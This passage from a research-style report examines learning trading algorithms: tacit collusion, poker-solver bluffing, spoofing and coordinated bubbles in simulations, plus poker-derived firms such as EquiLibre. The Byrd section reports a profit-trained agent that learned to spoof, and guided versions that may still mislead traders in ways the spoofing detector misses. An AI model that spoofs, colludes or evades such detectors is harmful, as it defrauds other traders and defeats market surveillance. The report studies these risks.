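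The paper says that firms commonly train algorithms in simulated markets to avoid the cost of live learning, and that hedge funds often do this before deploying a trading program. It describes the learning as pattern recognition, without any logical reasoning about rivals. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, adds that experiments on algorithms raise fewer doubts about real-world relevance than experiments on people. The slides also describe newer simulations in which trading programs create bubbles.

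A firm could run billions of practice rounds in a simulated market, but that doesn't explain why programs trained in different simulators would collude. Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulated sellers failed to collude with sellers they had not trained with. Dou and colleagues say in the March 2025 version of their paper that using the same algorithm helps collusion but is not necessary for it.

That version also argues that traders would choose to keep similarly basic algorithms, because an upgrade by one would push the others to upgrade until nobody made much money. This seems to overestimate firms' restraint. A trading firm that finds a better algorithm can profit from it until its rivals catch up, and the deviation test in the noisy market showed that such a profit was available.

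### Market makers that learn

Yang pointed out that over-pruning resembles a result by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo. They put Q-learning market makers into the Glosten–Milgrom market, where some customers know more than the market maker, and the programs did not undercut each other. The programs keep no record of past quotes, so they cannot punish a rival for undercutting. Yang attributed the result to Q-learning's tendency to make safe choices when profits are noisy.

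Cont and Xiong used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. Lillo and Macrì (2024) report in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* that Cont and Xiong's competing market makers learned to adjust their quotes and settled on spreads above the competitive level.

Wide spreads can also persist because undercutting a rival's wide quote earns less than matching it, even in a single round. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2022) studied Q-learning market makers in such a game, called a stag hunt. If undercutting in the earlier market-maker game earned 0.9 instead of 1.8, quoting wide would be the best reply to a rival that did the same, and no punishment would be necessary. Han's programs learned to cooperate without communicating, and adding market makers did not necessarily bring spreads down to the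 competitive level.

The tick size, the smallest permitted step between prices, can create such a situation. Suppose two market makers quote a four-cent spread and share the orders equally, and a narrower spread would attract no new customers. If the next permitted spread is two cents, a market maker that undercuts doubles its orders but halves its earnings on each, so it gains nothing. If it can quote three cents, its profit rises by 50%. Cartea and co-authors have studied the effect of tick size on algorithmic collusion in more detail. A smaller tick removes one reason to keep spreads wide, but market makers could still keep them wide by punishing any that undercut.

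### When both sides want a higher price

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which the market maker and its customer both benefit from a high price. One program represents all market makers and chooses how strongly purchases and sales move the price. The other represents everyone who trades with them and chooses how much to buy or sell. Both hold cash and shares, and each tries to increase the market value of its holdings. Neither can borrow, or sell shares it doesn't own.

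The two players trade cash for shares at a price that gives neither an expected advantage. Each player's expected gain is therefore the expected price rise multiplied by the number of shares it holds, so a higher price increases the paper wealth of both.

Suppose a share *φ* of trades are purchases, which raise the price by a fraction *b*, and the rest are sales, which lower it by a fraction *s*. The price keeps drifting above its fundamental value if

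φ log(1 + b) + (1 − φ) log(1 − s) > 0.

For example, if purchases and sales are equally common, and each purchase raises the price by 2% while each sale lowers it by 1%, the price will typically be about 63% too high after 100 rounds. Foscari and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, programs that repeatedly adjust their choices in the direction that raises their wealth reach this kind of behaviour in finite time. In their simulations, purchases came to move the price a lot and sales hardly at all. The incentive remained when the goal was long-run wealth instead of wealth after the next round.

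The incentive disappears when traders' holdings sum to zero, as in a prediction market, where every bet on an outcome is matched by a bet against it. A price rise then only moves wealth from one side to the other.

Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and do not expect real prices to rise without limit. The model treats all market makers as one, so it cannot show whether a single firm would want to make purchases expensive when customers could go to a competitor. The wealth may also exist only on paper, because selling the shares could bring the price back down. But the model's measure of success matters for solvers, because a trading program that values its holdings at the latest market price has a reason to push that price up, unlike a poker program, whose chips have a fixed value.

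### Two sellers with a deadline

Large investors often have to sell a block of shares by a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down, so they spread the sale over time. When two investors sell the same stock over the same period, each wants to sell before the other lowers the price.

Suppose two traders each have 100 shares worth $10 apiece and two periods in which to sell them. Every share sold lowers the price of all sales in that period by $0.002 and the starting price for the next period by $0.001. If both sell 50 shares in each period, each loses $25 compared with selling everything at $10. If one sells 55 in the first period and 45 in the second, its loss falls to $24.83 and the other's rises to $25.25. If both do this, each loses $25.15. Each trader therefore has a reason to sell early, even though the two lose least in total when both sell evenly.

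Lillo and Macrì trained two deep Q-learning programs on a longer version of this game. The programs' costs were below those in the Nash equilibrium, and their selling schedules were often closer to the cooperative one. Lillo and Macrì did not establish whether punishment caused these results, but suggested testing this with forced deviations. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), Koulouris and Campajola found that low costs were more common and lasted longer when programs had access to the history of prices and of their own trades during the sale. Making the programs more sensitive to the current price did not have the same effect.

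Koulouris and Campajola (2026) then ran the suggested test in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. They trained ten pairs of programs for 40,000 sales each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Each program had 100 units to sell in ten periods, with the same price effects as in the example above. Its inputs were the price history and its own trades, but not its rival's. All ten pairs had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both programs had sold evenly.

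To find a tempting deviation, the researchers trained a new program against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule, and it learned to do better than that schedule. They then forced one of the original programs to make the new program's first trade and let it trade freely afterwards. Its rival sold more than usual in periods two to five, while the forced program still had stock to sell, and less than usual later.

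To separate the gain from deviating from the loss from punishment, they compared three values of the deviating program's cost: C_B without the deviation, C_0 with the deviation but no response from the rival, and C_R with the deviation and the rival's learned response. The gain is C_B − C_0 and the loss is C_R − C_0. The loss was larger than the gain in all 10,000 test cases.

The punishment cost the rival almost nothing on average. Other selling schedules would have earned the rival more and hurt the first program less, so the first program's response was harsher than its own interests required. During training, similar deviations became more common until about the 18,000th sale and then declined, which is consistent with the programs learning to avoid punishment.

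This is some of the clearest evidence of learned punishment among trading programs, but it covers one deviation in one unusually quiet market. Price noise was practically zero, so a program could have calculated its rival's last trade exactly by dividing the price change by 0.001 and subtracting its own sales. The researchers leave stronger noise, more sellers and other deviations to future work. There is also reason to doubt that a good solver would punish so harshly, because a more accurate optimiser would switch to one of the schedules that earned the punisher more, which would weaken the threat.

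### Three tests from an electricity market

Generators that bid to supply electricity face a similar problem to traders, since they see prices but not each other's bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, propose three tests for tacit collusion:

- **Punishment.** If one generator starts maximising its immediate profit, the others should cut their bids for a while and then return to their earlier ones.
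- **Short-sightedness.** Programs trained with little memory and little concern for future profit should compete more.
- **Unused opportunities.** Each generator should have a profitable short-term deviation, but profits should end up lower once all of them start taking such opportunities.

Four generators learned to bid using TD3, a deep-learning method suited to choices on a continuous scale. They did not communicate when bidding, but during training the part of each program that evaluates bids could use information about the whole market, which separate companies would not normally share.

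Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated 18 markets and applied the tests to three that looked suspicious. They concluded that two, both with low demand, were consistent with tacit collusion. In the third, which had higher demand, competitors did not punish a deviation, and the researchers attributed the high prices to network bottlenecks. When power lines had unlimited capacity, prices were only modestly above the competitive level.

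The short-sightedness test gave mixed results even in the two low-demand markets. Short-sighted programs no longer punished deviations, but their bids did not consistently fall. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count the loss of punishment as support for collusion, but the lack of a consistent fall in bids shows that much of the high pricing did not depend on punishment. A similar check would be useful in a thinly traded share, where a market maker may be able to charge a wide spread simply because it has few competitors.

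### How the designs compare

| Study | Algorithm | Agents | Information | Result | Was punishment shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, low noise | Q-learning | 2 informed traders | Last price, last and current values | Profit gain of about 75% | Yes |
| Dou and colleagues, high noise | Q-learning | 2 informed traders | Last price, last and current values | Large profit gain | No, rivals ignored deviations |
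| Colliard, Foucault and Lovo | Q-learning | Competing market makers | No record of past quotes | No undercutting | No, impossible without memory |
| Han | Q-learning | 2 or more market makers | No communication | Wide spreads | Not needed in a stag hunt |
| Foscari and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 1 market maker, 1 customer | Noisy estimates of which changes raise wealth | Persistent overpricing | Not needed, shared interest |
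| Lillo and Macrì | Deep Q-learning | 2 sellers with a deadline | Separate learning | Costs below Nash level | Not tested |
| Koulouris and Campajola | PPO | 2 sellers with a deadline | Price history and own trades | Costs below Nash level in all 10 pairs | Yes, for one deviation |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | TD3 | 4 generators | Own results and all local prices | Prices above competitive level | In 2 of 3 markets tested |

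None of these studies used CFR or another equilibrium solver to choose trades. Several calculated an equilibrium, but only as a benchmark. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's third test came closest to using a solver. In it, the generators took turns switching to the bid that was best against the others' current bids. In the two markets that looked collusive, this switching generally reduced the generators' profits.

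CFR is unlikely to over-prune, because a few unlucky trades would not stop it from evaluating large orders. In the $12 example, if a Q-learning trader always buys three contracts, the solver's best reply is to buy 4.5. The solver would then earn $20.25, the other trader's profit would fall from $18 to $13.50, and the price would rise by $7.50, close to the $8 rise under competition. One good optimiser could therefore undo most of the damage to prices while taking the larger share of the profit.

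A price trigger would make deviating unprofitable for a solver. If the rival responded to a large order by buying four contracts for the next two periods, the solver would gain $2.25 once and then lose about $4. A solver trained against such a rival should therefore also avoid large orders. As in the market-making game, however, self-play from a random start would not produce the threat.

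## Simulations of manipulation: spoofing and coordinated bubbles

Unlike collusion, spoofing needs only one program, and it resembles the bluffs that poker solvers already make. Kuhn poker, the three-card game used earlier to explain CFR, is small enough to show why solvers bluff.

### Why poker solvers bluff

Each player puts in a chip and receives a card. The first player then bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. In equilibrium, a first player holding the jack, the worst card, bets with a probability α between 0 and 1/3. A first player holding the king bets with probability 3α, and one holding the queen never bets.

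The ratio of one to three comes from the second player's choice. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet can pay one chip for a chance to win the three already on the table. Calling breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff, and

α / (α + 3α) = 1/4.

If the first player bluffed more often than this, the second player should always call with the queen. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player should always fold it, and betting the king would win nothing extra.

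The second player calls with the queen one time in three. Suppose the first player bets the jack. Half the time, the second player has the king and calls, and the first player loses two chips. The other half of the time, the second player has the queen, and the first player wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips one time in three, which averages zero. Betting the jack therefore loses one chip on average, the same as giving up, but it means the second player cannot safely fold every queen when the first player bets a king.

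The first player can avoid bluffing by never betting (α = 0), but in every equilibrium the second player bluffs by betting the jack a third of the time after a check. Any solver that reaches equilibrium in this game therefore bluffs, although nobody programmed it to deceive.

Bluffing becomes profitable when the opponent makes mistakes. Against someone who folds every queen, betting the jack loses only half a chip on average, so the first player should always do it. The same bet loses two chips against someone who always calls.

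### From a bluff to a false order

A bet suggests a good card because players bet good cards more often. Similarly, a large displayed order to buy suggests that the price will rise. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this in Nasdaq data for April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the volume at the best buying price was more than twice the volume at the best selling price as when the imbalance was reversed. A spoofer relies on other traders treating a false order as genuine.

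The analogy is weaker on who reacts, because no trader has to respond to an order the way a poker player facing a bet has to call or fold. Many traders never look at the order book, and spoofing works only on those who do.

The costs also differ because a poker player cannot take back a bet, while a trader can usually cancel an order before anyone accepts it. In the earlier order-book example, a trader displayed false offers to sell 5,000 shares and saved $4 on a purchase of 200. If a large buyer accepted those offers and the trader had to buy the shares back for two cents more, the trader would lose $100. The false offers pay only if the chance of this is below 4%. If other traders became suspicious and cut their prices by one cent instead of two, the saving would fall to $2, and the chance of the loss would have to be below 2%.

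Spoofing would earn nothing if everyone ignored large orders. But traders would then lose the information in the genuine ones, so they might keep paying attention to large orders.

### How traders adapt to a spoofer

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates spoofing in a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each trader receives an imprecise estimate of what the asset is worth. Some rely on that estimate alone. Others also use recent orders in the order book to estimate the chance that an offer at each price would succeed, then choose the price with the highest expected gain. When demand looks strong, they offer higher prices.

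The spoofer displays false demand for 200 units in a book that normally holds about 12 units on each side when there are 28 traders and about 30 when there are 65. The model lets the spoofer react instantly, so its false orders never trade, which removes the main cost of spoofing.

To find out which strategies traders would choose, Wang and colleagues simulated thousands of sessions for each of many combinations of 11 strategies. They then used the average payoffs to search for approximate Nash equilibria. A game solver serves a similar purpose but searches vastly more strategies.

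The researchers first added the spoofer without letting the other traders change strategy. Prices rose wherever some traders were learning from the order book, and rose more in the smaller market. The learners lost a total of 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one, while the traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40, respectively. The net loss was about 1% of all gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger.

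Spoofing added little to the manipulator's profit. In the smaller market, a trader that bought one unit cheaply and later sold it earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it. In the larger market, spoofing raised its profit from 46.3 to 50.5. A spoofer with more units to sell would presumably have gained more, but selling them might also have pushed the price back down.

The researchers then let the other traders adapt. The results for three of the 65-trader markets are below. A range means the search found more than one equilibrium.

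| Market | Traders learning from the book: no spoofer | With spoofer | Gains from trade: no spoofer | With spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, poor private information | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium on both | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Volatile value, good private information | 37% | 0–29% | 42,455 | 39,502–41,815 |

In the first market, traders had poor information of their own and needed the order book, so most kept using it despite the spoofer. The change in their gains was too small to distinguish from chance. In the third market, traders could manage without the book, and in one equilibrium all of them stopped using it. Gains from trade were then 7% lower than without a spoofer, a much larger loss than spoofing caused before traders adapted. The search for equilibria was not exhaustive, so these markets may have others.

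Wang and colleagues also tried hiding the best price on each side of the order book from all traders. With the full book visible, a trader that could choose whether to spoof always did so in all three markets tested. With those prices hidden, it never spoofed in the most stable market, and in the other two it spoofed in some equilibria but not in others. Hiding prices also made the book less useful to honest traders, though in the moderately stable market the benefit of less spoofing outweighed this drawback.

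Individual traders could partly protect themselves by ignoring orders at one price level beyond the best quotes. In markets without a spoofer, they did about as well with this strategy as without it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in similar simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to others, in highly liquid markets.

### A program that learned to spoof

Wang and colleagues wrote their spoofing strategy by hand. They mention earlier work in which Martínez-Miranda and co-authors used reinforcement learning to model the conditions in which spoofing is effective. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a program trained only to make money would learn to spoof on its own.

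The simulated market had 1,000 traders who acted on their own estimates of value and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd added a Q-learning program that could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel or renew its offers, or do nothing. Each action was acceptable on its own. The program earned the profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days before each ten-day test.

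A restricted version of the program that could not place or cancel waiting orders made about $400 a day. With the full set of actions, the program made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the order size Byrd set. Neither its instructions nor its rewards encouraged spoofing, but a detector trained on a scripted spoofer gave its behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for another scripted spoofer and zero for an honest strategy.

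However, Byrd had already checked that a spoofing strategy could work with the same kinds of actions and market information. The program only had to find that strategy within a small set of possibilities.

The size of the profits depends on the fast traders never adapting. With the largest orders, each fast trader lost roughly $700,000 a day on average and kept trading the same way. A real firm would switch off its program long before that. Multiplying Byrd's average profits by the number of traders shows that the spoofer gained less than 1% of what the fast traders lost, and the 1,000 other traders gained the rest.

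### Training it not to spoof

Byrd then used the detector to guide the program's training in two ways. Reward shaping reduced the reward for a profitable trade if the program's recent behaviour looked like spoofing:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where *r* is the original reward and Θ is the detector's score for the last 20 actions. A trade that earned $1,000 with a score of 0.8 would therefore count as only $200. The other method, action reranking, left the rewards alone but made the program less likely to choose an action that would make its recent behaviour look more like spoofing.

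| Strategy | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily result of nine fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, honest | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning, restricted actions | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Scripted, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| Learning, reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

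The table leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately. Both methods cut the detector score by about 90% or more and left the program with roughly a third of the profit it made without restrictions. They also eliminated its rare, very large losses, which Byrd suspects happened when spoof orders traded by accident.

Byrd concludes that the guided programs made good profits without learning to spoof. The last column gives some reason to doubt this, because the fast traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did alongside the scripted honest trader, and the guided programs earned about 40 times as much as that trader. The guided programs may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest trader missed, or they may have kept misleading the fast traders in ways that the detector did not recognise. Byrd defines spoofing by the detector's score and acknowledges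 that guidance can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises.

A stronger optimiser could make this problem worse. A solver given the same modified reward would search for the most profitable behaviour with a low score, which might not be honest.

### When manipulation is the best strategy

Cartea and colleagues worked out when a market maker would manipulate the order book if it used any learning algorithm that eventually finds the best strategy. The market maker's objective rewards earning the spread and penalizes holding a large inventory. If it has bought too many shares, it can sell them immediately at the lower buying price, or offer them at the higher selling price and wait. A misleading buy order can shorten the wait by attracting other buyers.

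The choice depends on the market maker's aversion to holding inventory. If the aversion is weak, it keeps buying to earn more spread. If the aversion is strong, it sells immediately. At intermediate levels, manipulation can be the best strategy.

Such an intermediate range exists if offers to sell are more likely to succeed than offers to buy when buyers dominate the book, and the reverse when sellers dominate. For Intel, when buyers dominated the book, offers to sell succeeded within one second 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for offers to buy. The conditions held for Apple, Amazon and Intel whether the market maker acted every half second, every second or every five seconds. This means that some preferences would lead a market maker to manipulate the market, though actual market makers may not have them.

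The incentive to place a misleading order disappears as the spread approaches zero, because a waiting order then gets no better price than an immediate trade. The risk that someone accepts the misleading order also weakens the incentive. But in some cases the market maker would benefit if someone accepted it, because it could earn the spread on both trades. Cartea and colleagues use "spoofing" only for cases in which the market maker would be better off if the misleading order did not trade.

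This manipulation is the best available strategy, unlike the "artificial stupidity" that Dou and colleagues found, so a better learner would find it more reliably. A poker-style solver should do so too if its designer gave it the same market to solve. However, the model assumes that other traders respond to an imbalance in the same way no matter how often the market maker creates one. Manipulation might be less profitable for a solver trained against traders who could learn to give its orders less weight.

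Two learning market makers can also help each other manipulate the market. In simulations based on Amazon data, programs that kept learning while they traded began to exploit each other's misleading orders. When both started with the same unwanted inventory and acted every half second, over 50 trading intervals one manipulated about once and the other about 15 times. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as one program leaving the manipulation to the other so that their large orders would not cancel out.

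Language models have behaved differently so far. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and every conduct alert was for a model trading with itself. Byrd's program learned to spoof by adjusting its strategy over many sessions to increase profit, which these models were not doing.

### How speculators can profit from a bubble

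Traders can also manipulate prices with genuine trades. They can buy to start a price rise, wait for trend-followers to push the price higher, and then sell to them.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and its price rises by $1 for every 100 shares that traders hold. Two speculators each buy 100 shares in the first period, which raises the price to $102. In each later period, trend-followers hold 120 shares for every dollar the price rose in the period before. They hold 240 shares in the second period, and the price reaches $104.40 if the speculators keep theirs. In the third period the trend-followers hold 288 shares. If both speculators now sell, the price falls to $102.88 and each makes $88.

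Each speculator would do better by selling one period early, however. The profits are below in dollars, with the row speculator's first.

| | Other waits | Other sells early |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 88, 88 | −32, 140 |
| Sells early | 140, −32 | 40, 40 |

This has the same structure as the earlier market-making game. The speculators earn more if both wait, but each does better by selling early, whatever the other does.

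Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles to a coordinated bubble. First, the plan suits everyone at the start, but once the bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to abandon it. Second, a speculator who breaks the plan is hard to punish if no large bubble forms. In the example, when one speculator sells early, the price is only $101.68 a period later, so there is little overpricing left for the other to use against it.

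### Programs that plan ahead

Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether learning programs could overcome these obstacles. Their market has a few informed speculators, a group of trend-followers, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited capacity to correct it.

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls the programs in the group's earlier collusion study "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes. The new study uses "coupled Q-learning", also called AI planning, which gives a program some structure for anticipating how events will develop, including how its current trades will change the situation it faces later.

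In the example, paying $102 for a share worth $100 looks like a mistake. A reactive program would have to buy, wait and sell many times before the profit from the sale raised its estimate of how profitable the purchase was. A planning program can link the purchase to that profit sooner if it can predict that a $2 rise will lead trend-followers to hold 240 shares in the next period.

According to Goldstein, the planning programs respond to good news about an asset by pushing its price above the new fundamental value. They then unwind their positions as the price returns to that value, and profit at the trend-followers' expense. Reactive programs do not do this. Dou reports that the planning programs, which do not communicate with each other, settle on such strategies when trend-following is strong, and that they can also create negative bubbles, in which prices fall too far.

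Dou says "compounded price-trigger rules" sustain the coordination. Goldstein compares these rules to the price triggers in the collusion study but adds that a bubble requires something more complex. This fits the example, in which the speculators have to coordinate when they sell as well as how much they trade.

Goldstein illustrates the effect with a chart of one price path and reports greater volatility and fragility, but does not quantify how far prices overshoot or how much the speculators earn. The mechanism is plausible, but its importance in a real market is uncertain. It depends on how many traders follow trends and how much money arbitrageurs can use against them.

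Planning may not be necessary for every kind of coordinated attack. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, simulated ordinary Q-learning traders in a model of speculative attacks, where enough traders attacking together can cause a crisis. The Q-learning traders could coordinate on a crisis more effectively than human traders, particularly when the fundamental value was very uncertain. Joining an attack is simpler than building a bubble and agreeing when to leave it.

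### What a game solver would do with a bubble

Planning makes these programs more like poker solvers such as DeepStack, which also look ahead, whereas an ordinary Q-learning program only looks up an action in its table. A solver would also calculate how its rivals' incentives change at each stage, so it should predict the other speculator's incentive to sell early.

In the two-speculator example, regret matching would therefore lead the speculators to sell early, as it led away from wide quotes in the single-round market-making game. The price would peak at $102.40 instead of $104.40, and each speculator would earn $40 instead of $88. The speculators would wait only if the game were repeated and they had some way to punish early sellers. Standard CFR did not find such a punishment when it started from random play.

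Competition between solvers would shrink the bubble but not eliminate it. Even a single speculator could buy 100 shares at $101, sell them to trend-followers at $101.20 and make $20. This trade requires no collusion, and a solver could find it by looking one period ahead.

The profit depends on how the other traders in the simulator behave. If trend-followers held only 80 shares for each dollar of the last price rise, instead of 120, two speculators who sold early would each lose $40. A solver could therefore learn to exploit bubbles if its designer copies trend-followers' past behaviour from market data and keeps it fixed, but might not if the simulated trend-followers can learn from their losses.

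## Live markets: poker-derived trading systems and observed tacit collusion

A trading solver's behavior depends on the market it trains in and the goal its designer sets, and trading firms rarely publish either. EquiLibre's move from poker research into trading is the best documented, but most public information about it comes from interviews and funding announcements. The field evidence of tacit collusion comes from other settings, mainly human dealers on Nasdaq in the early 1990s and pricing software at German petrol stations.

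### EquiLibre and Tower Research Capital

Two of EquiLibre's three founders, Martin Schmid and Matej Moravčík, helped create DeepStack. They met the third, Rudolf Kadlec, at Google DeepMind. None of them had worked in finance before, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024). In late 2023 they agreed to work exclusively with Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency market maker in New York that gets trading signals from many independent teams. EquiLibre stayed independent but does not trade on its own. Partner firms put its algorithms on the exchange and may receive a percentage of the profits, Schmid says in *From Poker, to Google, to the New York Stock Exchange* (2025), an interview in Charles University's magazine, UK Forum.

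Exclusivity makes it less likely that rival firms will buy copies of the same solver, which is one route to collusion. Under the deal Bloomberg described, Tower's competitors could not buy EquiLibre's program, and reports from July 2026 still mention only one partner.

EquiLibre announced its latest funding round at the end of June 2026, which valued it at more than $500 million. It did not disclose how much it raised, but Cameron Sellers of Creandum, the fund that led the round, told TechCrunch on 30 June that it was the fund's largest investment in a company. The Recursive, a technology news site, puts the valuation at €438 million, about three and a half times that of the previous round. Most of the money will pay for computing power.

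Reports disagree about how much the agents trade. Tech.eu gives the company's figure of billions of dollars a day, and Sellers also describes a daily volume in the billions. SiliconANGLE's *AI stock trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026) gives a figure of billions a month. The difference matters because only a trader large enough to move prices can help sustain collusion. US share trading typically totals well over $500 billion a day, so $3 billion a day, for example, would be less than 1% of the total, and $3 billion a month would be about 0.03%. Either could still be a large part of the trading in a few shares, but the company has not said how its volume is spread across shares.

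EquiLibre also says it has never had a losing month. The Recursive points out that the company has published no performance data to support this, but the claim is believable for a high-frequency trader. If a program makes an average of $1 per trade with a standard deviation of $100, then after a million independent trades its expected profit is $1 million with a standard deviation of only $100,000, so a loss is practically impossible. Virtu, another high-frequency market maker, disclosed in a 2014 filing that it had lost money on one trading day out of 1,238. A record like this suggests a small advantage repeated very often, but it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from better predictions, faster computers or weak competition.

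EquiLibre's claim to be the first to use reinforcement learning agents live on major markets is more doubtful, because in 2020 Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, a program that uses deep reinforcement learning to carry out clients' large orders. The claim may be true in a narrower sense, such as for agents that decide what to buy. Aiden's task resembles the one in Koulouris and Campajola's simulations of two sellers with a deadline.

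### What is known about the method

EquiLibre advertises its use of game theory and reinforcement learning, and SiliconANGLE reports that the founders carried over self-play from DeepStack. Tower's chief investment officer, John Cogman, told Bloomberg about "deep reinforcement learning techniques", and Schmid told UK Forum that EquiLibre runs a neural network trained with algorithms similar to those it used for poker. None of these accounts mentions CFR.

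Many reinforcement learning methods also train programs against copies of themselves, so self-play does not imply CFR. CFR started from random play and moved straight to narrow quotes in the small market-making game, whereas Koulouris and Campajola's reinforcement learning programs learned to retaliate in their simulations. If EquiLibre relies mainly on deep reinforcement learning, such simulations are a better guide to its agents than the theory of CFR, despite the company's origins in poker.

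The speed of trading also suggests that the live system differs from DeepStack. DeepStack could take several seconds over a decision. EquiLibre's algorithm acts within fractions of a second on small price movements, according to Brejlová's *Tři Češi z DeepMindu získali obří investici na projekt* (2026) and a Czech news report. That leaves little time for a long search. EquiLibre may search during training and deploy only the resulting network, or it may run a much shorter search on faster hardware.

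It is also unclear whether the agents keep learning once they are deployed. The Recursive says they "continuously adapt to changing market conditions" after training on historical and live data. This could mean that a network that no longer learns applies a fixed rule to new prices, that the company retrains the network every night, or that the network learns during the trading day. Only the last two would allow the agents to develop new habits with the rivals they meet. Nightly retraining on recorded prices would make this difficult, because the records do not show how rivals would have responded to different orders.

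The company also hasn't said whether its agents post quotes or only accept other traders' quotes. An agent that never posts quotes cannot widen the spread or place a conventional spoof order. It could still collude by trading less aggressively on its information, as the informed traders do in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

Academic work connected to Schmid gives some idea of the training problem, though it does not describe the company's system. *Multi-agentní burzovní prostředí pro hledání robustních strategií pomocí zpětnovazebního učení* (Mikuláš, 2024), a Charles University thesis on which Schmid was a consultant, presents a simulated trading environment that includes practical factors such as transaction costs. Mikuláš trained strategies with R2D2, an extension of deep Q-learning whose network retains information from earlier steps. R2D2 did better than other reinforcement learning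 methods and traditional strategies such as buying and holding, but transaction costs made the task much harder. Although the English title calls the environment "multi-agent", the thesis mainly studies how well strategies carry over to unfamiliar market conditions, and its abstract reports no results on learning agents adapting to one another.

A Delft University of Technology thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play and Domain Randomisation for Robust Market Making*, comes closer to a market in which collusion could arise. Its market makers train in a simulated limit order book against earlier versions of themselves. The simulator can also change liquidity, volatility and order flow in every episode to keep agents from depending too much on one kind of market.

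Training of this kind could make collusion less likely but spoofing more likely. Frequent changes in conditions and opponents should make it harder for two agents to learn to hold back from competing with each other, just as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study colluded less when a competitor entered and left at random. But if earlier versions of the agent respond to displayed orders, the latest version could learn to mislead them.

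### Schmid's answer on manipulation

When UK Forum asked whether algorithms could dangerously manipulate the market, Schmid said the company has to design many safeguards to meet regulatory requirements. Schmid added that a trader makes lasting profits only by removing inefficiencies, which "benefits everyone".

Schmid did not describe the safeguards, so it is hard to judge them. Trading firms commonly limit order size, the number of messages sent to the exchange and the losses a program may make. These limits would contain a malfunctioning program but would not necessarily stop a misleading order of ordinary size. A firm can add a spoofing detector, but Byrd's experiments suggest that a program may keep profiting from behaviour the detector misses. Tower has reason to take surveillance seriously because it settled US spoofing charges in 2019 over trading by former employees. Tacit collusion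 is harder to guard against because an agent that does not undercut a rival would not normally trigger an alert.

The argument about inefficiency is partly right. A trader who buys a share for less than it is worth pushes the price closer to its value and makes a profit. But the informed traders in the earlier $12 example earned more as a cartel, because they removed less of the inefficiency.

Traders can also make lasting profits by creating inefficiencies. A spoofer, for example, can profit as long as other traders keep reacting to its false orders. Schmid's two explanations for profit, luck and the removal of inefficiencies, leave out this possibility.

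Traders can profit from removing an inefficiency without much benefit to anyone else. Suppose news makes the share in the order-book example worth $100.10. The first trader to react can buy at $100.02 before the market maker cancels its old offer. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages to study such races. The races often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose in them. Prices would have adjusted almost as quickly without the races.

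None of this suggests that EquiLibre manipulates markets. Schmid was answering one question in a general interview, and he may well be right about how the company makes its money, but profitability alone cannot prove that he is.

### Other links between game solving and trading

Susquehanna, a large trading firm, uses poker to teach new traders how to make decisions under uncertainty. It employs Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman, who wrote *The Mathematics of Poker*. Chen heads its statistical arbitrage department, according to the Sloan Sports Conference. He has also lectured on Cepheus, the program that used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em. His slides, *Cepheus and Computer Poker Algorithms*, state that the views are his own. Someone in a senior trading role therefore understands CFR well, but there is no public evidence that Susquehanna trades with it.

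Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two creators, founded Strategic Machine, which licensed the technology behind the program. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the licence was exclusive. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* lists finance, investment banking, strategic pricing and electricity markets among the possible uses of these methods, along with political campaigns and video games.

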